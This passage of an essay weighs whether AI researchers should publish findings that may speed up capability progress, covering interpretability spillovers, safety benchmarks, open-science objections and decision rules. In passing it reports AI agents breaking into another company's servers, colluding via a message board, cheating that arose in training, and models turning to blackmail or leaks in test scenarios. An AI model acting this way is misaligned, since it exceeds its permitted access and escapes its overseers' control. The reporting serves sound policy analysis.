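In December 2022 a paper introduced Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), an architecture that replaces most or all of a transformer's attention with state space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, while H3's grows only slightly faster than the length itself, so H3 can handle longer texts.

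State space models before H3 were bad at recalling details. H3's designers studied this weakness with a task called associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and must then supply the partner of one item. Induction heads do much the same job in transformers. The designers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, sketched how a small attention model could solve the task, and built layers that could do something similar. The designers of Hyena, a follow-up architecture, also credited interpretability research.

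*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. But its author thought the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the best available. A commenter knew of other capability papers that credited interpretability, but of none whose methods had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or kept their advantage at larger scales. These were opinions from 2023, and nobody had measured the effect.

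The counterfactual effect was probably smaller still. H3 takes its name from HiPPO, an earlier method for state space models, so that line of research didn't depend on induction heads. Anthropic's work showed the designers clearly what their model lacked, but they might have discovered this by testing it.

However, interpretability hadn't done much for alignment by then either. A critic in the same discussion could name only one new alignment method that came from it, steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. Others suggested one or two more. The critic argued that exploratory research tends to help capability first, because more people work on capability and its problems are easier, and recommended studying models' values instead. H3 is weak evidence for secrecy because, although it shows that interpretability can inspire capability research, the effect seems to have been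 tiny.

### Leake's call for silence

In 2024 Tamsin Leake extended the argument to almost all ideas about AI. She wanted researchers to share them only in private with people they trusted, and to say nothing if they couldn't do that safely. Like the pessimists, she argued that far more people work on capability than on alignment, but she added that alignment is harder and that even a small push in the wrong direction matters. She also argued that repeating an idea that is already public can do harm, because many people who could use it aren't paying attention to it. She made an exception for research on what goals to give an AI, but not for research on how to make it adopt them.

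Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied that ideas are easy to come up with, and that the valuable knowledge is which ones work. Gao added that capability researchers ignore most suggestions without strong experimental evidence. Chan agreed, and thought people outside the leading laboratories often overestimate how new their insights are. By this argument, a tested method with results at several scales deserves more care than a speculative essay, which does little harm.

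Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that if more than ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, moving every safety researcher to capability would speed it up by less than 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing, capability research couldn't slow by more than that unless they contribute more to it, on average, than capability researchers do. Safety research, however, might slow by half.

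The next table applies the slack model to this argument, with dangerous capability 36 months away and adequate alignment 42 months away. It assumes that there are ten capability researchers for each safety researcher and that not publishing removes the whole side effect. B means the same as before.

| B | Delay to dangerous capability | Silence helps if safety research slows by less than |
|---|---|---|
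| 10% | 11 days | 0.8% |
| 100% | 3.6 months | 8% |
| 10 times | 36 months | 46% |

Not publishing would do harm in all three cases if it halved the speed of safety research. But Greenblatt only supposed the 50% figure, and a good private network might reduce the loss to a few percent. Not publishing would then help if B were 100% or more. Leake conceded that no infrastructure for such a network existed.

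Leake's conclusion also follows if most published "safety" research does not improve safety, because stopping it would not make AI less safe. But someone who believes that has a simpler reason to object to the research, and should want the researchers to work on something else.

Safety researchers might still have unusually valuable ideas about capability. A commenter cited RLHF as proof. Greenblatt doubted this, and thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by working on capability directly, as the OpenAI scaling researchers did. The history of GPT-3 supports his view. On this evidence, a general rule against publishing safety research that also improves capability would probably harm alignment more than it slowed capability, although a rule covering only a few exceptional findings might not.

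### Measuring side effects

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued that safety research should make AI safer than ordinary gains in capability would. Their approach suggests testing a method by applying it to a model and measuring the change in both safety and general capability. For instance, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures tends to make it worse at classifying ordinary ones, so this method does little to advance general capability.

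People disagree about how to weigh a method's safety gain against its capability gain. If the standard is the ratio of safety to capability, a method that adds one unit of safety and no capability beats one that adds ten units of safety and one of capability. Christiano prefers the method that adds more safety, and would subtract the harm of acceleration from the safety gain. Subtraction fits the slack model better, because the outcome in that model depends on how many months each date moves.

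In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything separate from capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked whether the models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the models rank in the same order on both, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

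| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GCG | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests Ren and colleagues examined closely tracked capability. They warn that developers can present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing, and recommend that researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. RLHF trains models to give answers people prefer, so it will raise scores on MT-Bench, which they found hardly separates alignment from capability.

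More capable models score higher on some safety tests, but this correlation doesn't show whether a particular piece of safety research makes models more capable. A new jailbreak defence could do so even though resistance to jailbreaks doesn't generally rise with capability.

Later studies cover agents, and their results are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. More capable models completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour). When the study grew to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared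 with 18. Correlations from a few models can therefore be misleading, and the *Safetywashing* study used only 26.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) also finds that capability and safety gains in agents are only partly correlated. It reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerabilities by much more than general gains in capability would predict, which suggests that safety research can improve safety beyond what capability gains bring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, however, that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. A method can therefore improve a model's behaviour while the model's growing abilities make it more dangerous overall.

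An author can still estimate the side effect of a single method by applying it to an otherwise unchanged model and expressing any capability gain as a saving in compute. If the gain is equivalent to 2% more compute, the twelvefold yearly growth used earlier gives

ln 1.02 / ln 12 = 0.008 years, or about three days.

Rediscovery and incomplete adoption would reduce this further. If the method also brings alignment forward by a week, publishing it increases slack.

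RLHF might well have passed this test, since by Christiano's account it improved OpenAI's models only modestly, and the test would not have measured any effect on investment. An author should therefore also ask whether a safety method fixes a fault that stops companies from selling their models. If it does, the commercial effect could be much larger than the gain in capability, though rival companies would also have a strong reason to fix the fault themselves.

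## Open-science objections to counting speed as a harm

Most of the safety researchers who disagreed with Leake accepted that speeding up AI can do harm, but doubted that silence was a good remedy. Advocates of open science make similar arguments about capability findings, but some of them also deny the harm. If they are right, an author has no acceleration hazard to worry about. But if faster progress does harm, that harm still counts even if secrecy is a poor remedy, and a few findings may be dangerous enough to withhold.

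### Denying that speed is harmful

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, rejects the sign premise. He was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay on pacing, that he opposed slowing AI down and that an AI takeover was science fiction. He thinks current models mostly reproduce existing knowledge, except in mathematics and programming. He expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, so that no system suddenly becomes powerful enough to rule people. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported the same confidence earlier that month.

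LeCun makes a similar exception for self-improvement. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that it hardly works outside coding and mathematics. But AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results, so the exception covers most of what worries pessimists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to understand the physical world either. LeCun's forecast that human-level AI will take much longer than two or three years is a better argument for publishing, because others would rediscover a finding in that time, removing most of its direct effect. The resulting speed-up would be small, but it could still be harmful.

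AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, 27% thought the current pace was right, about 35% wanted slower progress and a similar share wanted faster. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress, three times as many as wanted "much slower".

A newer survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers 2024, and its full title describes their expectations of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". University College London polled 4,260 researchers that summer and found them divided over AI's effects on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). All three surveys came before the Hugging Face incident and the staff statement on pacing, so they are poor evidence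 of what researchers think about speed now.

### Almost every good paper speeds up AI

If speeding up AI is a reason to withhold a paper, it seems to be a reason to withhold nearly every AI paper. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, comes closest to this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he argued against requiring developers to get a licence to build general-purpose models. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm, so a rule that demands this guarantee keeps the tool from almost everyone. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses.

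He was arguing against licensing, but his argument also applies to papers. Better training methods, better datasets and clearer textbooks all help with nearly everything AI does. An author who treated any contribution to progress as a reason not to publish could release very little.

Such a rule would also break a norm that most researchers hold. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences. 84% thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% thought the same of the trained model. An author can follow this norm and still limit a misuse hazard by describing the method and withholding the model. This is much less effective against an acceleration hazard, since the description is often what helps other developers.

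Most of the same researchers accepted some limits on openness. In the survey, 59% agreed that institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. But the question was about ethical implications in general, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted the answers as interest in preventing misuse. Only 17% of the people they contacted responded.

The best reply to the objection is to set a limit. The next table shows how large a gain a method would need to exceed various limits, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year and three of five frontier developers adopt the method.

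| Speed-up the rule tolerates | Smallest gain it would catch |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.01 times |
| 1 week | 1.08 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |

A one-day limit would threaten much of the field, while a three-month limit would apply to the transformer and very little else. The 1.3-times method, which brought AI forward by 23 days in the earlier example, would exceed a one-week limit but not a one-month limit.

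A threshold also lets many small gains through. If 4,000 papers a year each brought AI forward by an hour, together they would bring it forward by 167 days, and even the one-day rule wouldn't stop any of them. This matters less if a few findings produce most of the progress, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. But the transformer's reach surprised even its authors. So Howard's objection defeats a rule with no threshold, while a rule with a high threshold may fail because authors don't recognise the findings it was meant for.

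Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do harm only when somebody uses them. This claim has held up less well, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during internal testing. Howard could count a test as a use, but then regulating uses would mean regulating part of development too.

### Secrecy removes outside checks

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, LeCun argues for publication because researchers who don't publish can fool themselves. He says he has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy at industrial labs and look amazing because nobody challenged them. In his view, publication lets outsiders try to reproduce or beat a result, and researchers who expect peer review use better methods from the start.

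The scaling laws are a good example, since a rival laboratory, DeepMind, found the mistake in Kaplan's advice. If OpenAI had kept the advice to itself, DeepMind would have had no published rule to test, and OpenAI might have followed the mistaken advice for longer.

However, this example shows why the argument won't persuade a pessimist. Correcting the mistake sped up everyone training very large models. Someone who wants AI to arrive later has no reason to regret an uncorrected error that wastes a developer's compute. LeCun warns that the more secretive researchers become, the more they slow themselves down, which a pessimist could count as an advantage of secrecy.

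He may also overstate how much secrecy slows research. He thinks a problem people can solve in secret was probably not very hard, and that secretive companies struggle to build first-rate research groups. But OpenAI kept its recipe for o1 secret and still made a very large gain. It started from published work, including the transformer, so its success doesn't show how a company would do in a field where everyone kept secrets.

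The objection is much stronger when the errors concern safety. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) compares AI with cryptography, where designers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. It warns that many security flaws in AI may go undetected without similar openness about algorithms and how developers apply them. One such flaw is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A pessimist should want outsiders to find these flaws, because an unsafe training method does more damage when only its owner can examine it.

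The usual reply is that outsiders can check an unpublished method. METR and Redwood Research learned how OpenAI's agents had cooperated because OpenAI let them investigate. A paper on the training method would probably not have mentioned the agents' message board. Amodei's plan starts with this kind of access. But a handful of invited experts can't replace thousands of readers, and the company decides what they may publish, as METR found when Anthropic cut its report. Private review answers the objection only if the reviewers can report what they find without the company's permission.

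### The finder goes on using the finding

Howard's main worry in 2023 was that restricting AI would concentrate power. He considered two futures. In one, AI stops improving before it becomes very dangerous, and the restrictions turn out to be unnecessary. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and the restrictions leave it with the few companies that control the full models, while everyone else gets a narrow service such as a chat window.

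The gap then grows, because people with full access can use AI to build better AI. Outsiders who want to compete must spend heavily on a model of their own or steal one, so the restrictions favour the rich and the unscrupulous. The argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, and it gets stronger as AI gets more powerful. But Howard also reassured readers that they had time, citing an estimate, which now looks much too confident, that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was less than 1%.

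A secret training method has the same effect on a smaller scale, since whoever finds it can use it and others can't. In June 2026 Howard drew on this point to argue, in a proposal reproduced by Willison (2026), that anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement should require the laboratory with the best model not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse, by using its top model for such research and hindering others who tried. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but was describing what he thinks a sincere supporter of one would do.

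The frontier could keep advancing under Howard's rule, although he says that it wouldn't, by definition. Suppose the leading laboratory's model scores 100 on some measure and the second laboratory's scores 90. The second laboratory could use the better model in its research and build one that scores 105. The restriction would then pass to the second laboratory, and the first could use the new model to reach 110. The rule would also keep every lead short, and race theorists consider short leads dangerous.

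The proposal works better as a test of motives. If a university group withholds the 1.3-times method and doesn't use it, nobody benefits until somebody else finds it. A leading developer that withholds the method but uses it to train its next model can't justify its secrecy by saying that powerful AI should come later.

It can still argue that a careful leader needs its margin to be able to pause, but that argument concerns the race rather than speed. The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law partly satisfies Howard's rule, although it wouldn't give outsiders access to the new model during the wait.

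LeCun also worries about power over information. He expects people to get almost everything they read through AI assistants, and thinks it would endanger democracy if a few American and Chinese companies owned them all. Governments can also restrict closed models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 LeCun condemned the US for blocking foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, and compared the decision to banning the printing press. He promotes Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared open model by exchanging its parameters while keeping their own data private.

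Publishing a method spreads power less than its supporters hope, because a method is of little use at the frontier without chips. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could. The largest model the volunteers built had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Publishing methods helps a second large company far more than it helps a university or a small country, so it may replace a monopoly with four or five companies without spreading power much further.

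### Outside safety researchers fall behind

EleutherAI's main reason for releasing models was safety. It thought the first transformative AI might simply be a larger transformer, and that researchers should study transformers while they were still harmless. GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so EleutherAI considered models of that size safe enough to examine. Interpretability researchers need the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman later told US senators that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on what such models could do, where they failed and how they were biased.

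Some advocates of open science accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that secrecy delays alignment. In the slack model, their claim is that publication brings alignment forward by more than it does dangerous capability.

Whether openness has declined depends on what one measures. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the share of empirical AI research that others could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimate is based on how well papers documented their work, not on rerunning the experiments. Papers that shared code and used open datasets became five times as common.

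The leading companies, by contrast, seem to be becoming less open. Google's transformer paper gave the settings needed to rebuild the model, but seven years later OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how to reproduce it. In 2026 Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* described LeCun's company, which publishes research, as an alternative to "increasingly closed frontier labs". The two trends are compatible because the study of reproducibility covers only published papers, so a company that stops publishing a line of research doesn't lower the average.

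The effect on outside research is harder to measure, but the rush of work that followed DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 suggests that OpenAI's secrecy about its own reasoning model, o1, had held back university research. This doesn't settle the case for publishing, since much of that work presumably made models more capable.

Other causes contribute to the gap between companies and universities. Even with full instructions, few outsiders could have afforded the computing power to copy GPT-3. Laboratories are also drawing professors and students away from universities, and publishing more papers wouldn't by itself bring them back. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise to govern what the laboratories build.

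A defender of secrecy can also argue that a company could give selected researchers access to its models while keeping its training methods private. Someone looking for signs of deception inside a model needs its parameters, but seldom needs to know how to train it 1.3 times as efficiently. The company might hesitate to release the models to everyone because, as Amodei argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a developer can't revoke access or update safeguards once the parameters are public.

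The two can't always be separated in safety research. The cheating behind the Hugging Face incident developed during training, and nobody can study how training produces such behaviour without knowing roughly how the training works. EleutherAI's objection still holds for training methods like these, though it is weak for most efficiency gains.

Outside researchers now have strong open models to study, but this depends on developers such as DeepSeek continuing to publish. If every developer withheld capability findings to avoid speeding up AI progress, these researchers would lose the models that make secrecy at other labs tolerable.

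### The claim is hard to test and good for business

A company that says its findings are too dangerous to share also keeps them from its competitors. LeCun has accused Anthropic of exploiting this for years. In 2025, Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. He responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture is when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

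In November 2026 LeCun went further, writing that Amodei had been exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports the post and Anthropic's reply that it never sought a ban.

Amodei had said the same in July, in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His company had just declined to join Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others in a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models. Those companies have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models, and LeCun's company competes with the laboratories he criticises. A motive is a reason to examine a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Some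 who say AI is moving too fast have also made sacrifices for that view, as OpenAI did when it put its largest planned training run on hold.

A more serious objection is that outsiders can't test a laboratory's claim that publishing a finding would speed up AI. When the laboratory withholds the finding, they don't know what it was, how much it would have sped up AI, or whether a rival already had it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky. Similarly, a laboratory could give an independent body a sealed, dated description of each finding it withholds, with an estimate of how long rivals would take to find it. When someone else published the method, the body could compare the dates. After a few dozen cases, everyone would know roughly how long the laboratory's findings usually stayed secret.

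Such a record would test only the premise that publishing speeds up AI progress. It couldn't show whether the delay did any good, because nobody would see what would have happened if AI had arrived earlier. The critics can fairly raise this point against pessimists, but it also applies to accelerationists, who can't show that the delay did harm.

### What the critics would withhold

None of these critics demands that researchers publish everything. EleutherAI said it wouldn't release a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than GPT-3 had, because nobody could know what it might do. LeCun accepts that safety or geopolitics could justify a higher bar for publication, even though that would slow science. A good deal of what makes a frontier model work is applied engineering, and LeCun also accepts that companies keep this to themselves. He argues that much of it depends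 on details of their own systems and wouldn't make a useful paper.

All three would probably tell the university group to publish its 1.3-times method, since it is a general technique that poses no special danger and the group has no product to protect. If a leading company had found the method and withheld it, citing the dangers of speed, Howard would want to know whether the company had also stopped using it.

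## Decision rules when nobody knows whether faster is better

An author can weigh all these arguments and still not know whether faster AI progress is good or bad. Hobbhahn and Räuker compared four views, ranging from opposing anything that speeds up AI to welcoming faster progress once alignment looks solved, and couldn't identify one as clearly best. The author still has to decide whether to publish, because leaving the paper unpublished while undecided has the same effect as choosing to withhold it.

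### Expected value

One approach is to put a probability on each possibility and compare averages. Let p be the probability that faster progress is harmful. Let H be the harm from each month of speed-up if it is, mostly lost time for alignment work, and G the gain from each month if it isn't, mostly lives saved by earlier cures. Let d be the counterfactual speed-up in months and B, as before, the value of everything else that publication brings. Publishing is then worth

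B + d × [(1 − p) × G − p × H].

This is above zero, so the author should publish, when

p < (B/d + G) / (G + H).

Suppose H is 10, G is 4 and B/d is 1, all in the same invented unit. The threshold is then 5/14, or about 0.36. An author should publish if they think there is a 30% chance that speed is harmful, but withhold if they think the chance is 40%.

The next table keeps B at 1 and changes only the size of the speed-up. The 23-day and six-day rows are for the 1.3-times method, for milestones within six months and at two years respectively, counting follow-on research.

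| Speed-up from publishing | Publish if p is below |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% |
| 1 month | 36% |
| 23 days | 38% |
| 6 days | 65% |
| 3 days or less | any value |

The last row begins where d equals B/H, which here is a tenth of a month. Below that point, the other benefits of publishing outweigh the harm from the speed-up even if faster progress is certain to be harmful, so a convinced pessimist and an accelerationist would both publish. They need to settle whether faster progress is good or bad only for findings with a larger speed-up.

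This result depends on B staying the same while d shrinks. A method that saves little compute may also be of little use to readers, and if B falls in proportion to d, the threshold stays at 36% for every paper. But some benefits don't depend on the speed-up. Outsiders can check the work, students can learn from it, and a negative result can save other groups from repeating an experiment. The last row doesn't cover a minor efficiency trick with none of these benefits, though little is at stake in that case.

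The rule's main weakness is that H is a guess, and people can choose a value that gives the answer they want. If H is 100 instead of 10, the threshold for a one-month speed-up falls from 36% to 5%. Someone who counts future generations could easily defend the higher figure. An author can guard against this by repeating the calculation with the values of H and G that somebody who disagrees would use. If the answer stays the same, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision about that paper.

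### Waiting

An author can publish a withheld paper later but can't recall a published one. The formula leaves out this asymmetry because it treats publication as a choice between now and never. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* describes the same asymmetry in biology, where a single well-meaning scientist can make a dangerous technique permanently public.

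Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that somebody could clear for farming. The farm's value is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information. Clearing it now would destroy any such information, while waiting leaves time to look for it. Delay has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision-maker will learn something by waiting.

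If p is 30%, d is one month, and the other figures are as before, publishing now is worth 1 + 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.8, so the expected-value rule favours it. But if a six-month wait would reveal whether speed is harmful, an author who waited would publish only if it wasn't, which is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

That figure assumes that the author learns the answer during the wait and that nobody else publishes first. The table relaxes both assumptions. If somebody else publishes first, the author's later choice changes nothing, so it counts as zero. An author who learns nothing publishes at the end of the wait.

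| Chance that the wait settles the question | Nobody else publishes | 50% chance that somebody does | 80% chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Waiting beats the 0.8 from publishing now in only three of the nine cases, and the table leaves out what readers lose while they wait.

Whether an author would learn anything by waiting six months depends on where the evidence comes from. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, where people discover a technology's effects simply as time passes, from learning by doing, where they discover them only by scaling it up. If people can find out whether AI is dangerous only by building more capable AI, the whole field would learn little by pausing. A single author who waits can learn more, because other developers carry on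 and the author can watch what happens.

The most informative evidence may arrive too late to be useful. An author who delays publication to wait for evidence should be able to say what it is and roughly when it will come, because waiting without a specific question and an end date amounts to withholding the work. For example, an author might wait to see whether an alignment method that works on this year's models also works on the next generation.

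Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far a technology can scale in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A laboratory could borrow the idea by capping the total speed-up from the papers it releases each quarter, although the proof doesn't cover that use.

Waiting to publish can also be pointless if others rediscover the result, and it doesn't delay everyone equally. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the release of AI systems that both attackers and defenders could use. Withholding a system delays only those who can't get the same capability another way, and these may be the defenders.

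The same arithmetic applies to a training method. Suppose frontier developers would take six months on average to find it and university safety groups would take two years, with a constant chance of success each day. If the author withheld the method for a year, 86% of the developers would have it by the end of that year, but only 39% of the safety groups would. The delay would mainly affect the safety groups, which there was least reason to hold back.

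Rivalry also makes people less willing to wait. In standard investment theory, the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the case for waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that this can fail in a race to build AGI. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so in Tan's model its size doesn't affect when either side chooses to deploy, and both deploy too early. Academic researchers face a milder version of this pressure, since a group that waits may lose the credit for its discovery. Only the group bears that loss, so it doesn't belong in B.

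Option value may matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. An author might do better to spend a spare month improving the estimates of d and H.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even when everyone is honest and cares only about the common good. If publishing a finding would be harmful, and each of N groups has a probability e of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is

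1 − (1 − e)^N.

With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, that is 65%. No group has to be reckless.

One of their possible examples is from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

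Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under it, people in this position should act alone less often, so that together they publish neither too much nor too little. The groups could pool what they know, though that may spread the finding further. They could also hold a majority vote and abide by it. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go and follow that result. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is about 1 in 7,000.

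The same problem appears in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision. If a laboratory requires every reviewer's approval, its most pessimistic reviewer effectively decides what gets published. With ten reviewers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper, 65% of good papers are never published.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that careful authors can correct for the unilateralist's curse without a vote. An author's decision to publish matters only if everyone else who holds the finding stays silent, which suggests that they judged it harmful. Suppose there are three groups, each right 75% of the time, and the finding is equally likely to be good or harmful before anyone judges it. A group that favours publishing, and infers that the other two don't, should put the chance that the finding is good at 25%.

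But if every group reasons this way and stays silent, silence is no longer evidence of anything. The essay's solution is for each group that favours publication to publish only some of the time. The table applies this to 15 groups that are each right 75% of the time.

| How the groups decide | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
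| Each group in favour publishes with a 14.6% chance | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |
| Any group can block | Almost never | 99% |

Voting is by far the best rule, but it is hard to arrange for AI findings. Companies that keep their methods secret don't know who else has them. A company's silence is also poor evidence of what it thinks, because it may stay silent to protect its lead. A single group can achieve little by holding back alone. If nine other groups each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, there is a 61% chance that at least one will.

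Groups have sometimes acted together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. They knew who was in the field and what work they were pausing, which made agreement much easier than it would be for secret training methods.

Others doubt that people need more encouragement to conform. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back, and that lone dissenters such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis have done much good. Bostrom and colleagues accept much of this, and admit that their principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam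 War was going. But they think the old bias against acting alone may have largely disappeared from science, where people win prizes for being first.

In AI, extra caution about acting alone probably makes more sense for university researchers than for company researchers. University researchers need publications, while company researchers usually need permission to publish. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers.

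Voting also can't make up for knowledge that nobody has. It cancels out independent mistakes, but if all ten groups have read the same arguments and made the same error about the effects of speed, they will confidently make the wrong decision. Not every disagreement comes from an error, either. Two groups may agree on every probability and still vote differently because only one of them counts future generations.

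### Precaution

A common rule for dangerous technology is to avoid an action that might do serious and irreversible harm until someone shows it is safe. Lewis and colleagues recommend a mild version for biology. They think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it. This is sensible when withholding information does little harm, as is often the case with a recipe that would mainly help attackers.

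A rule against possibly deadly actions gives no answer when speed and delay may both lead to deaths, because it forbids both publishing and withholding, and the author has to do one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies. Bostrom, quoted in Import AI (2026), replied that one "could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible.

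Comparing worst outcomes doesn't settle whether to publish, because extinction is possible whether AI progress speeds up or slows down. If the worst result of delay were a late cure, the author should withhold, since extinction seems worse. Tan cites economists who think deep uncertainty about catastrophes justifies aggressive precaution, because ordinary expected-value calculations fail. But delay might also let a careless developer overtake a careful one, or an overhang might produce a sudden jump in capability. The author therefore still has to estimate whether extinction is more likely with faster or slower progress, even though the rule was meant to work without such estimates.

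Caution can make it harder to find out how dangerous something is. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins.

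Gan shows how much a regulator would need to know to guard against both moving too fast and delaying too long. In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to let no AI milestone arrive more than a year late. Safety research must reduce the danger from the final model about 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months even with all the computing power, and development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

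### Cluelessness

Some philosophers would say that all of these calculations rely on knowledge that nobody has. James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of their actions, and used this as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* by separating simple cases from complex ones.

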